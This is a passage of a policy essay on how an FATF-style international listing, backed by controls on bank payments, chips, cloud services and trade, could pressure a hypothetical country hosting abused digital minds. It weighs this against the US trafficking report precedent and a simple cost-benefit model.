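Suppose the evaluators began with an even chance that abuse was occurring (*p* = 0.5). If the chance of detecting existing abuse (*d*) is 80 per cent, a report of no cases reduces the chance of abuse to about 17 per cent. If *d* is 2 per cent, the same report reduces it only to about 49 per cent.

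Evaluators could test a country's inspectors by planting 20 decoys in its data centres, each a program that used as much computing power as an upload and gave off the same outward signs but contained no mind. If the inspectors found 12, they would probably catch about 60 per cent of similar operations, and would miss all of three such operations only about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they had also found 30 real cases that year, the true number would be around 50. It could be a good deal higher, because real abusers would presumably hide better than the evaluators' decoys, and somebody in the ministry might tell the inspectors where the decoys were.

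Searching the servers would be more direct. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned computers, and they suggest a way to do so without exposing trade secrets. A digital inspector with full access would report only whether it had found a crime, then discard its memory of everything else. Its source code could be public so that both sides could check it. But governments that refuse to let foreigners into their military bases would be unlikely to admit a foreign digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman also concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Programmers can already run calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, but today this is too slow to simulate a brain.

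Even an inspector who found a running upload might misjudge whether it was suffering. *The problem of artificial suffering* explains Metzinger's view that the only evidence of suffering may be what the sufferer can observe from the inside. The inspector could ask the upload, but its owner might have edited it to say that it was happy. Comparing the upload with an unaltered copy of its original scan would reveal the editing, which is reason enough for a licensing authority to keep such a copy.

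### Grading states on human trafficking

The United States already grades other governments on human trafficking, a hidden abuse in which people are sold and exploited for sex or labour. The State Department has published its Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. It puts the best performers in Tier 1 and the worst in Tier 3, where they can lose some American aid. In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. The department graded 187 countries in 2019, including the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report*.

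The first US report grading countries on human trafficking appeared a year after governments agreed on a definition of trafficking in a UN protocol. *Human Trafficking* (Kelley 2017) treats that definition as essential background to the grading. A list of countries that host the abuse of digital minds would also need an agreed definition of that abuse, though it might not need the ten years of preparation that the FATF took.

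The State Department mostly avoids counting trafficking victims. Its tiers measure what governments do against trafficking because prevalence is so difficult to measure, as the Heritage Foundation's *How to Assess Human Trafficking in Asia* explains. Only the watch list takes prevalence into account.

In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) tested whether the report led countries to make trafficking a crime. They counted a country as having done so only if its law covered both sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children, with minimum sentences of at least three to five years. Fewer than 10 per cent of countries had outlawed trafficking when the grading began, and about 70 per cent had a decade later. Their main analysis followed some 160 countries from 2000 to 2011 and compared countries in the report with those the State Department had not yet included. It controlled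 for factors such as civil liberties, the share of women in parliament and how many neighbouring countries already had a law.

| Grade | Rate of passing a law, compared with countries not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times as high |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times as high (weak evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times as high |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times as high |

Suppose that a country outside the report had a 4 per cent chance of passing a law each year. Its chance of passing one within five years would be 18 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for a similar country on the watch list.

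Kelley and Simmons accept that their statistics cannot prove cause and effect. The State Department added countries to the report when it had good evidence of at least 100 trafficking cases, so these countries already differed from those left out. But the size of the trafficking problem did not predict which countries passed laws, and the main results held when Kelley and Simmons excluded either the report's first four years or all EU members. The grades also tended to be worst where reform was least likely, in countries with more corruption and fewer civil liberties.

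Money seems to have mattered little, since American aid on its own had almost no effect on whether a country passed a law against trafficking. Being in the US trafficking report made a difference even to countries that received no aid. Kelley and Simmons suspect that trafficking grades work through ministers' embarrassment and pressure from local campaigners, while the FATF's lists may work through markets. In 2008 Pakistan's Interior Ministry boasted that an upgrade from the trafficking watch list had improved the country's international standing.

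This is encouraging for a list of upload havens, which banks would not enforce at first. However, Kelley and Simmons expect grades to put the most pressure on governments where people already feel strongly about the issue. Ministers don't want to be known for tolerating slavery, but a listing as an upload haven might not embarrass them if most people in their country think of uploads as software.

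### Laws and victims

There is much less evidence that the report has helped victims. American auditors at the GAO found that the State Department had not systematically assessed the report's effectiveness, and that the report's effect on governments was "not well understood". When an interviewer for Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy asked Kelley in 2019 how the grading was making a difference for victims, she said the biggest success was getting countries to have laws on the books.

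Prosecutors seldom use those laws. They brought only 10,572 trafficking cases worldwide in 2021, according to a CNN (2023) opinion piece whose writers work against trafficking and think the emphasis on prosecution has failed. The International Labour Organization's best-known estimate, from some years earlier, was 21 million victims. That is roughly one prosecution for every 2,000 victims, though one case can involve many victims. Other researchers estimate more than twice as many victims. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Reforming the Trafficking in Persons Report* concludes that the lack of data makes it hard to know whether current strategies reduce trafficking.

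Kelley and Simmons cite a conference paper suggesting that strict law enforcement makes trafficking between countries less likely, so the new laws may have done some good. But after two decades of grading countries, nobody can say with confidence how much. The effect on the abuse of uploads would be even harder to measure, because trafficking victims can at least sometimes escape, tell the police what happened, and be interviewed by researchers.

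### Grades that changed for political reasons

In 2015 Reuters reported that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's trafficking experts. The experts won only three of 17 disputes over grades that year, the worst result in their office's 15-year history, according to Mother Jones' *State Department Officials Overruled Their Own Human Trafficking Experts* (2015). They wanted Malaysia, Cuba and China in Tier 3, but all three ended up on the watch list. The Reuters article, carried by The Daily Star as *US watered down trafficking report*, described pressure to inflate the grades of 14 strategically important countries. The Intercept's *Political Staff Overruled "Purists" at State Department Who Tallied Slavery Problems* (2015) notes that some diplomats argued the experts should not be "purists".

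Malaysia had just discovered dozens of suspected mass graves of migrants. A Tier 3 grade would have kept it out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal that President Obama was trying to get through Congress. The United States was also reopening its embassy in Cuba. The State Department denied any political motive, but its experts lost these arguments in exactly the cases where a bad grade would have been politically awkward.

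The State Department also grades its own government. ATEST (2026), an American coalition against slavery and trafficking, argued that the US government's recent cuts to anti-trafficking work abroad should count in its grade. Kelley had defended the top grade in 2019, arguing partly that the United States was far ahead of most countries in Tier 2. She added that a downgrade would let those countries see themselves as its peers and make excuses. This last point may be true, but it concerns the effects of a downgrade rather than whether the United States had earned the top grade.

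If one powerful government graded countries on their treatment of uploads, it would face the same temptations, and more of them if its own companies or army ran copies. Shared evaluations like the FATF's are safer, but they do not stop governments from trading favours in private. A body that rated how countries treat uploads could make such favours more embarrassing by publishing the evaluators' original rating next to the final one.

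## What a list could withhold from a haven, and whether that would be enough

Even an accurate rating would do little harm to Hosta unless other countries then withheld something it needed. Researchers who want to regulate AI much as the FATF regulates finance have worked out what countries could withhold, though they were concerned with dangers other than the abuse of digital minds.

### Proposals to govern AI on FATF lines

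*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed proposal, an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting agreed safety standards. Aviation already works partly like this. If a country fails to supervise its airlines to the international standard, American regulators can stop those airlines from operating in the United States.

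Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Under most international agreements, each government hopes to leave punishing offenders to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with Hosta could lose its own certificate. They admit that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

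Trager and colleagues point to the FATF's success in raising the share of countries that comply with its recommendations from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Those figures are about laws, which even the FATF's critics agree it can change. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues concede that the FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial equipment all over the world. Under this proposal, governments would agree on broad norms, and panels from the public and private sectors would judge companies and countries by results. Those that complied would get access to markets, and the rest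 would face rising costs. Wagman thinks this would require an understanding between the United States and China and a coalition as broad as the G20, but does not say which goods or services members would withhold.

Both proposals aim to protect people from AI, and neither considers harm to digital minds. More recent work has the same aim, but some of it is closer to Hosta's case. *Beyond Training* (2026) is about controlling how people run AI systems after training them, which is relevant because Hosta's company runs minds but doesn't train them. The paper considers three analogues and calls the FATF's regime the closest, ahead of drug safety monitoring and aviation reporting.

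Others are more doubtful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows registries and certification from bodies like the FATF but calls for binding rules that inspectors can verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that every such analogy has significant limitations. The Responsible AI Institute recommends the FATF as a model for the G7's work on AI but acknowledges complaints that the FATF generates too many requirements.

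Governments have not yet gone as far as any of these proposals. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and supported by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of AI, and its opposition matters a great deal because it has more control than any other country over most of what a list could withhold.

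### Bank payments

Foreign customers pay Hosta's company in dollars, so its income passes through correspondent banks in the United States. Lagarda and Verastegui note that correspondent banking has become more concentrated as it has shrunk, so if those banks closed the accounts of Hosta's banks, replacements might be hard to find. Cutting off the whole country would also hurt its importers and families. Banks could instead refuse payments to the company alone.

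The company could evade a narrow ban by setting up a shell company abroad to send its invoices. A customer's bank would then see an ordinary payment to an office-services firm in Delaware.

Customers could also avoid correspondent banks by paying in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens whose value follows the dollar and which people can send directly to each other. But the company would probably have to exchange them for ordinary money to pay for electricity, and the FATF wants governments to make crypto exchanges check their customers. Wagman, who helped shape these rules, says more than 120 countries have adopted them.

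Many of them apply it badly. When the FATF (2026) published its latest review of the crypto rules in July, evaluators had rated one jurisdiction fully compliant, 34 per cent largely compliant, 43 per cent partially compliant and 22 per cent non-compliant, according to Notabene, which sells compliance software to crypto firms. 21 Analytics' *2026 FATF Targeted Update Summarised* (2026) adds that many countries have trouble moving from legislation to supervision and enforcement. In October, a summit of banks, officials and charities concluded that criminals were moving money through stablecoins and online games faster than rules could follow, according to GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026).

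Customers who already had something to hide would be willing to pay in stablecoins. But an insurance company that buys clerical work has auditors, who would ask why a supplier accepted only stablecoins. If payments were blocked, Hosta's company might therefore stay open but lose most of its respectable customers.

### Advanced chips

Far fewer firms control the supply of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that Nvidia's chips provided over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has the vast majority of the capacity to make the most advanced chips. It also controls nearly all of the specialised packaging that joins these chips to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, as Epoch AI explains. Together, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore stop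 most new sales to Hosta.

Hosta could turn to China, where Huawei has its own manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory. China will want most of those chips itself, but Hosta might not need many.

Nobody knows how much computing power an upload would take. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy needs ten H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Hosta's company would then need 50,000 of them to run 5,000 copies. By January 2026, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The company's 50,000 would be about 0.3 per cent of that total, and an export ban cannot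 recall chips that somebody already owns.

Smugglers could supply more chips. In March 2026, an FBI investigation led to the arrest of three people who had allegedly signed false statements that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not going to China (BISI, *AI Chip Smuggling*). If each server held eight chips, which is common, the order contained 6,000 chips, enough for 600 uploads on the assumption above. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says tens of thousands of chips get past American controls each year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* found vendors openly selling controlled H100s at a market in Shenzhen, although Nvidia's chief executive has said there is no evidence of any diversion.

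The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This would help with new chips, but many older ones could not support it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, though it predicts that buyers would hide behind shell companies.

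A chip ban would therefore be most effective against a country that had not yet built its data centres. If Hosta already had them, the ban would limit the company's growth and slowly raise its costs as chips failed and competitors bought more efficient ones.

### Cloud services

If the company could not get chips, it could rent computers in other countries and control them from Hosta. The rental market is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They use much of it themselves, so their share of what outsiders can rent may differ. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

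The American government could on its own close most of the market to Hosta, but its export controls were written for physical chips. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, lists the Remote Access Security Act among recent bills that would close gaps in those controls.

The company could respond by renting through a subsidiary or a shell company. Chinese AI companies may already have done something similar with chips. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether they obtained advanced Nvidia processors without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. American officials replied that the licence rule applies to such subsidiaries wherever they are.

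The company could also rent from small providers. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, data centres would need a licence only above a certain size, such as 1,000 chips. If an upload needed ten chips, a centre just below that limit could run 99 uploads without a licence. A limit that high makes sense for frontier AI models, which take many thousands of chips to train, but a standard for uploads would need a much lower one.

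Larger providers might not notice the abuse either, because they do not usually inspect what their customers run.

### Trade

Governments could also refuse to import what Hosta sells. No small group of countries controls the world's imports the way a few firms control chips, so a ban would need many participants. Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group and using access to its markets to attract others.

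Clerical work is harder to stop than cargo. Customs officers cannot tell which country a spreadsheet came from, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is more difficult to control than physical goods. Hosta's company could sell its work to a firm in a certified country, and that firm could resell it under its own name. Importing countries could require buyers to find out who did the work, and could punish those who didn't try, but inspections would seldom catch small buyers.

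A boycott of all Hosta's exports would be easier to enforce but much crueller, since fishermen and hotel staff would lose their jobs over servers they had nothing to do with. It would also be harder to defend under trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules allow restrictions that protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Trade judges might not agree that an upload has a life to protect, so the exception for public morals looks safer. In 2014 the World Trade Organization's appeals judges accepted that concern about cruelty could justify the European Union's ban on seal products, though they found that the EU had applied it unfairly.

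### Who would punish the firms that carried on

A listing alone would give banks no legal reason to drop Hosta's company, since no regulator yet fines them for serving it. Chip makers and cloud companies are in the same position.

Chips would be the easiest to control, because the United States already prosecutes people who break its export rules. It could require a licence for chip exports to Hosta without first settling whether uploads can suffer. Restricting cloud companies would require a new rule, which Congress could model on the export controls.

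Governments could apply their existing money-laundering laws to banks. The FATF recommends that these laws cover the proceeds of all serious crimes. If a country made the abuse of uploads a serious crime, as the draft standard requires, the company's earnings could become criminal proceeds there. A bank that knowingly handled them would be breaking the law, and a bank that suspected their source would have to report them.

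However, the FATF lets countries limit this rule to acts that are also crimes where they happened. If Hosta had never outlawed the abuse, some countries' courts would treat the company's money as clean. An agreement on uploads would have to close this gap by requiring each member to apply its own definition of the crime to money from abroad.

Members would also have to check that the others were enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues' condition for certification would help, because evaluators could ask how many firms a country had fined for dealing with Hosta. The condition would be weakest against the United States, because punishing it would mean giving up American chips and banks, which few countries could do without.

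### A simple model of Hosta's choice

Suppose the members had agreed on all this. Comparing what a listing would cost Hosta with what the company brings in gives a rough idea of whether Hosta would give up the company. All figures about Hosta below are illustrative.

Let *H* be Hosta's yearly income from hosting the company, *C* the yearly cost of reform, *p* the chance that a haven gets listed, and *L* the loss if it does. If Hosta keeps the company, it can expect *H* − *pL*. If it reforms, it gets −*C*. Hosta therefore does better by reforming when:

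*pL* > *H* + *C*

Hosta's economy produces $2 billion a year, or $500 million a quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that a grey-listing reduces inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, which for Hosta would be $6.5 million to $13 million a quarter. Assuming the fall lasted a full year, the loss would be $26 million to $52 million. Suppose reform costs $5 million a year, mostly for inspectors and prosecutors.

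| Hosting income | Hosting income plus cost of reform | Chance of listing needed if the loss is $52 million | Chance needed if the loss is $26 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $15 million | 29% | 58% |
| $80 million | $85 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

If Hosta earns $10 million, it should reform if it thinks a listing is fairly likely, but if it earns $80 million, it should keep the company even if it is certain to be listed.

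The model overstates the list's effect because it treats lost inflows as lost income. If a foreign bank doesn't lend Hosta $10 million, Hosta loses only what it would have gained by using the money, since it would have had to repay the loan. Suppose each dollar of lost inflows reduces Hosta's income by 25 cents. The loss then falls to between $6.5 million and $13 million, and keeping the company is the better choice even if Hosta earns only $10 million from it.

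A longer time horizon may also favour the company, because its fees arrive every year, whereas the estimated fall in inflows covers only the few quarters around a listing. If the fall lasted one year and Hosta looked five years ahead, it would weigh a loss of at most $52 million against $75 million in fees and reform costs.

Other considerations favour the list. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is an average, and capital inflows fell further in countries that were more open to foreign capital, by 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP compared with 1.9 per cent in less open countries. Hosta's loss would be near the top of the range if it were an offshore financial centre. Ministers may also overestimate the damage and act accordingly. The estimate is for the grey list, and countermeasures could cost far more.

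Other countries could also change the result by reducing Hosta's hosting income instead of increasing its loss. Suppose they made it a crime to buy the company's services, and nine-tenths of the customers left. If the government's income fell in proportion, it would drop from $80 million to $8 million. Hosta would then weigh a loss of $26 million to $52 million against a gain of $13 million from keeping the company, and a 50 per cent chance of listing would be enough even at the bottom of that range. With the more cautious assumption of 25 cents on the dollar, the loss would at best match the gain. But the company might go bankrupt before the government had to decide whether to keep it.

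Going after the customers would also do much less harm to everyone else in Hosta. But it would be more work for foreign governments, which would have to investigate their own companies instead of just adding a country to a list.

### How the three Hostas would respond

If Hosta can't police the company, the government earns nothing from it, so *H* is zero. But suppose reform would cost the government $60 million, to build a competent inspectorate and take control of the area around the servers. That is more than the largest loss in the table, so listing Hosta would make it poorer without giving it a reason or the means to act.

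Foreign help would do more. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would monitor companies for any country that asked, so the country would only have to punish offenders. If foreign help cut Hosta's share of the cost to $10 million, a moderate chance of being listed would be enough to make it act, and a government that already wanted the servers gone might act without a threat.

The model fits best when Hosta is unwilling. But it treats the country as a single person weighing gains against losses, when the minister's cousin gets a salary from the company, importers pay the higher bank charges, and the cousin has no reason to care about the importers' losses. A listing would work faster if the people who lost money had influence over the government, as Thailand's bankers did, and it might fail if the company's friends controlled the ministries. Other countries could freeze those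 friends' assets abroad, but that would be a sanction on individuals, which the FATF's lists don't impose.

If a ministry runs the servers, Hosta may have no customers to lose. Hosting is then worth whatever its rulers gain from the copies' work, and a government that wanted the copies for weapons research could easily value that work more than everything it would lose by being listed. Countermeasures have not changed the minds of the governments of Iran and North Korea about activities they consider essential. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme because they expect agreement on it to be slower and harder.

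Withholding chips could still limit how many copies the ministry ran. A ban that kept it to 500 copies instead of 5,000 would mean 4,500 fewer possible victims, even if Hosta never reformed. The members would do better to judge the ban by how many copies it prevented than by whether the government gave in.

### Abuse that needs no customers

Some people would torment uploads for enjoyment and sell nothing, so blocking payments and boycotting exports could not ruin them. A rich man with five stolen copies might need only 50 chips. These would cost about $1.6 million at the price of the servers in the March arrests, and no bank would find the purchase unusual.

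The best reply is that a list puts pressure on governments, and this man's government has little to gain from protecting him. He pays no licence fees and employs no one. In the model, Hosta's hosting income would be close to zero, so even a small threat should persuade it to outlaw what he does and let the police search his house.

The abuser would be hard to find because his computing would fall far below any reasonable limit for licensing data centres. Police would have to rely on informers, traces left by the people who traded the stolen files, and the abuser's wish to show others what he had done. A list could make sure that a country had investigators and that they answered requests from abroad, but finding the abuser would still depend on their work.

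The objection therefore holds for cruelty by individuals, but it is weaker for large-scale abuse, because someone has to pay for the hardware and electricity. On the assumptions above, 5,000 copies would draw at least 33 megawatts, which a small country's power company would almost certainly notice.

### A trade that moves to another country

If Hosta closed the company, the owner could send the files to another haven within hours. The FATF has long had the same problem with money. *Beyond Training* argues that the FATF's regime survives substitutes such as cryptocurrency and informal transfers only because countries built ways to co-ordinate across borders.

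Data centres are harder to move than files. An owner who moved one would have to find chips, electricity and a government willing to take the risk, and might lose customers during the move. A new host that knew it could be listed would charge more. Each move should therefore make the business a little smaller and less profitable, even if the business survived.

But displacement could also make the last haven harder to persuade, because it would gain business from the countries that reformed. Suppose ten countries each earn $10 million from hosting such companies, and the list persuades nine of them to stop. If half of the business in those nine moved to the tenth, that country's income would rise to $55 million. It would then weigh a loss of at most $52 million against a total of $60 million, and would rationally refuse to reform.

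The members could reduce this danger by evaluating likely hosts at the same time and warning the countries where the company might go next before they came to depend on its fees. Acting against customers would help most, because a company that moves its servers still has to sell to the same people. None of these measures would stop a government that ran uploads for its own purposes from taking in the files.

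### Harm to the uploads themselves

Most troublingly, pressure could hurt the people the list is meant to protect. Just as a money launderer may shred documents when the police approach, the owner of Hosta's company might delete the copies, because they are both the evidence against him and the witnesses.

Governments could make deleting an upload worse for its owner than surrendering it. The draft standard requires the police to save any upload they find. The law could go further and treat destroying an upload as a more serious crime than running it, with a much lighter sentence for anyone who hands over every copy intact. Inspectors could secure the storage before questioning anyone. Paying owners to surrender copies would be a mistake, because they could make more to sell.

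Even so, some owners would delete their victims, and people will disagree about how bad that is. If a copy has suffered without pause for a year and would otherwise suffer for ten more, deleting it ends the suffering but also ends a life that someone might have saved. But leaving Hosta alone would not keep the copies safe. Owners can already delete them whenever they stop being useful, and can make new victims as long as the business is profitable.

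Other uploads might be living in Hosta lawfully. A woman who had herself scanned before she died might run on a server there, with her children abroad paying the electricity bill each month. If their bank stopped sending money to Hosta, the operator could switch her off. That could end her existence, or at least pause it indefinitely, which is worse than the hardship a blocked payment causes a living migrant's family. A chip ban would threaten her more slowly, as the hardware wore out.

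A new regime would need more than a formal exemption like the FATF's for aid and remittances, because many banks would find it troublesome to check payments for an upload's upkeep. The regime could appoint a bank to handle these payments, with members covering the bank's costs, and let suppliers sell spare parts to operators that inspectors had approved.

A list could also help lawful uploads leave. A year of observation before any listing, like the one the FATF allows, would give time to pause those who agreed, move their files to a certified country and restart them there. Governments would have to admit them, as they now admit refugees, and pay for their computing if nobody else would. Unregistered uploads would get none of this help, so a government that expected to list Hosta would first need to find out who was living there.
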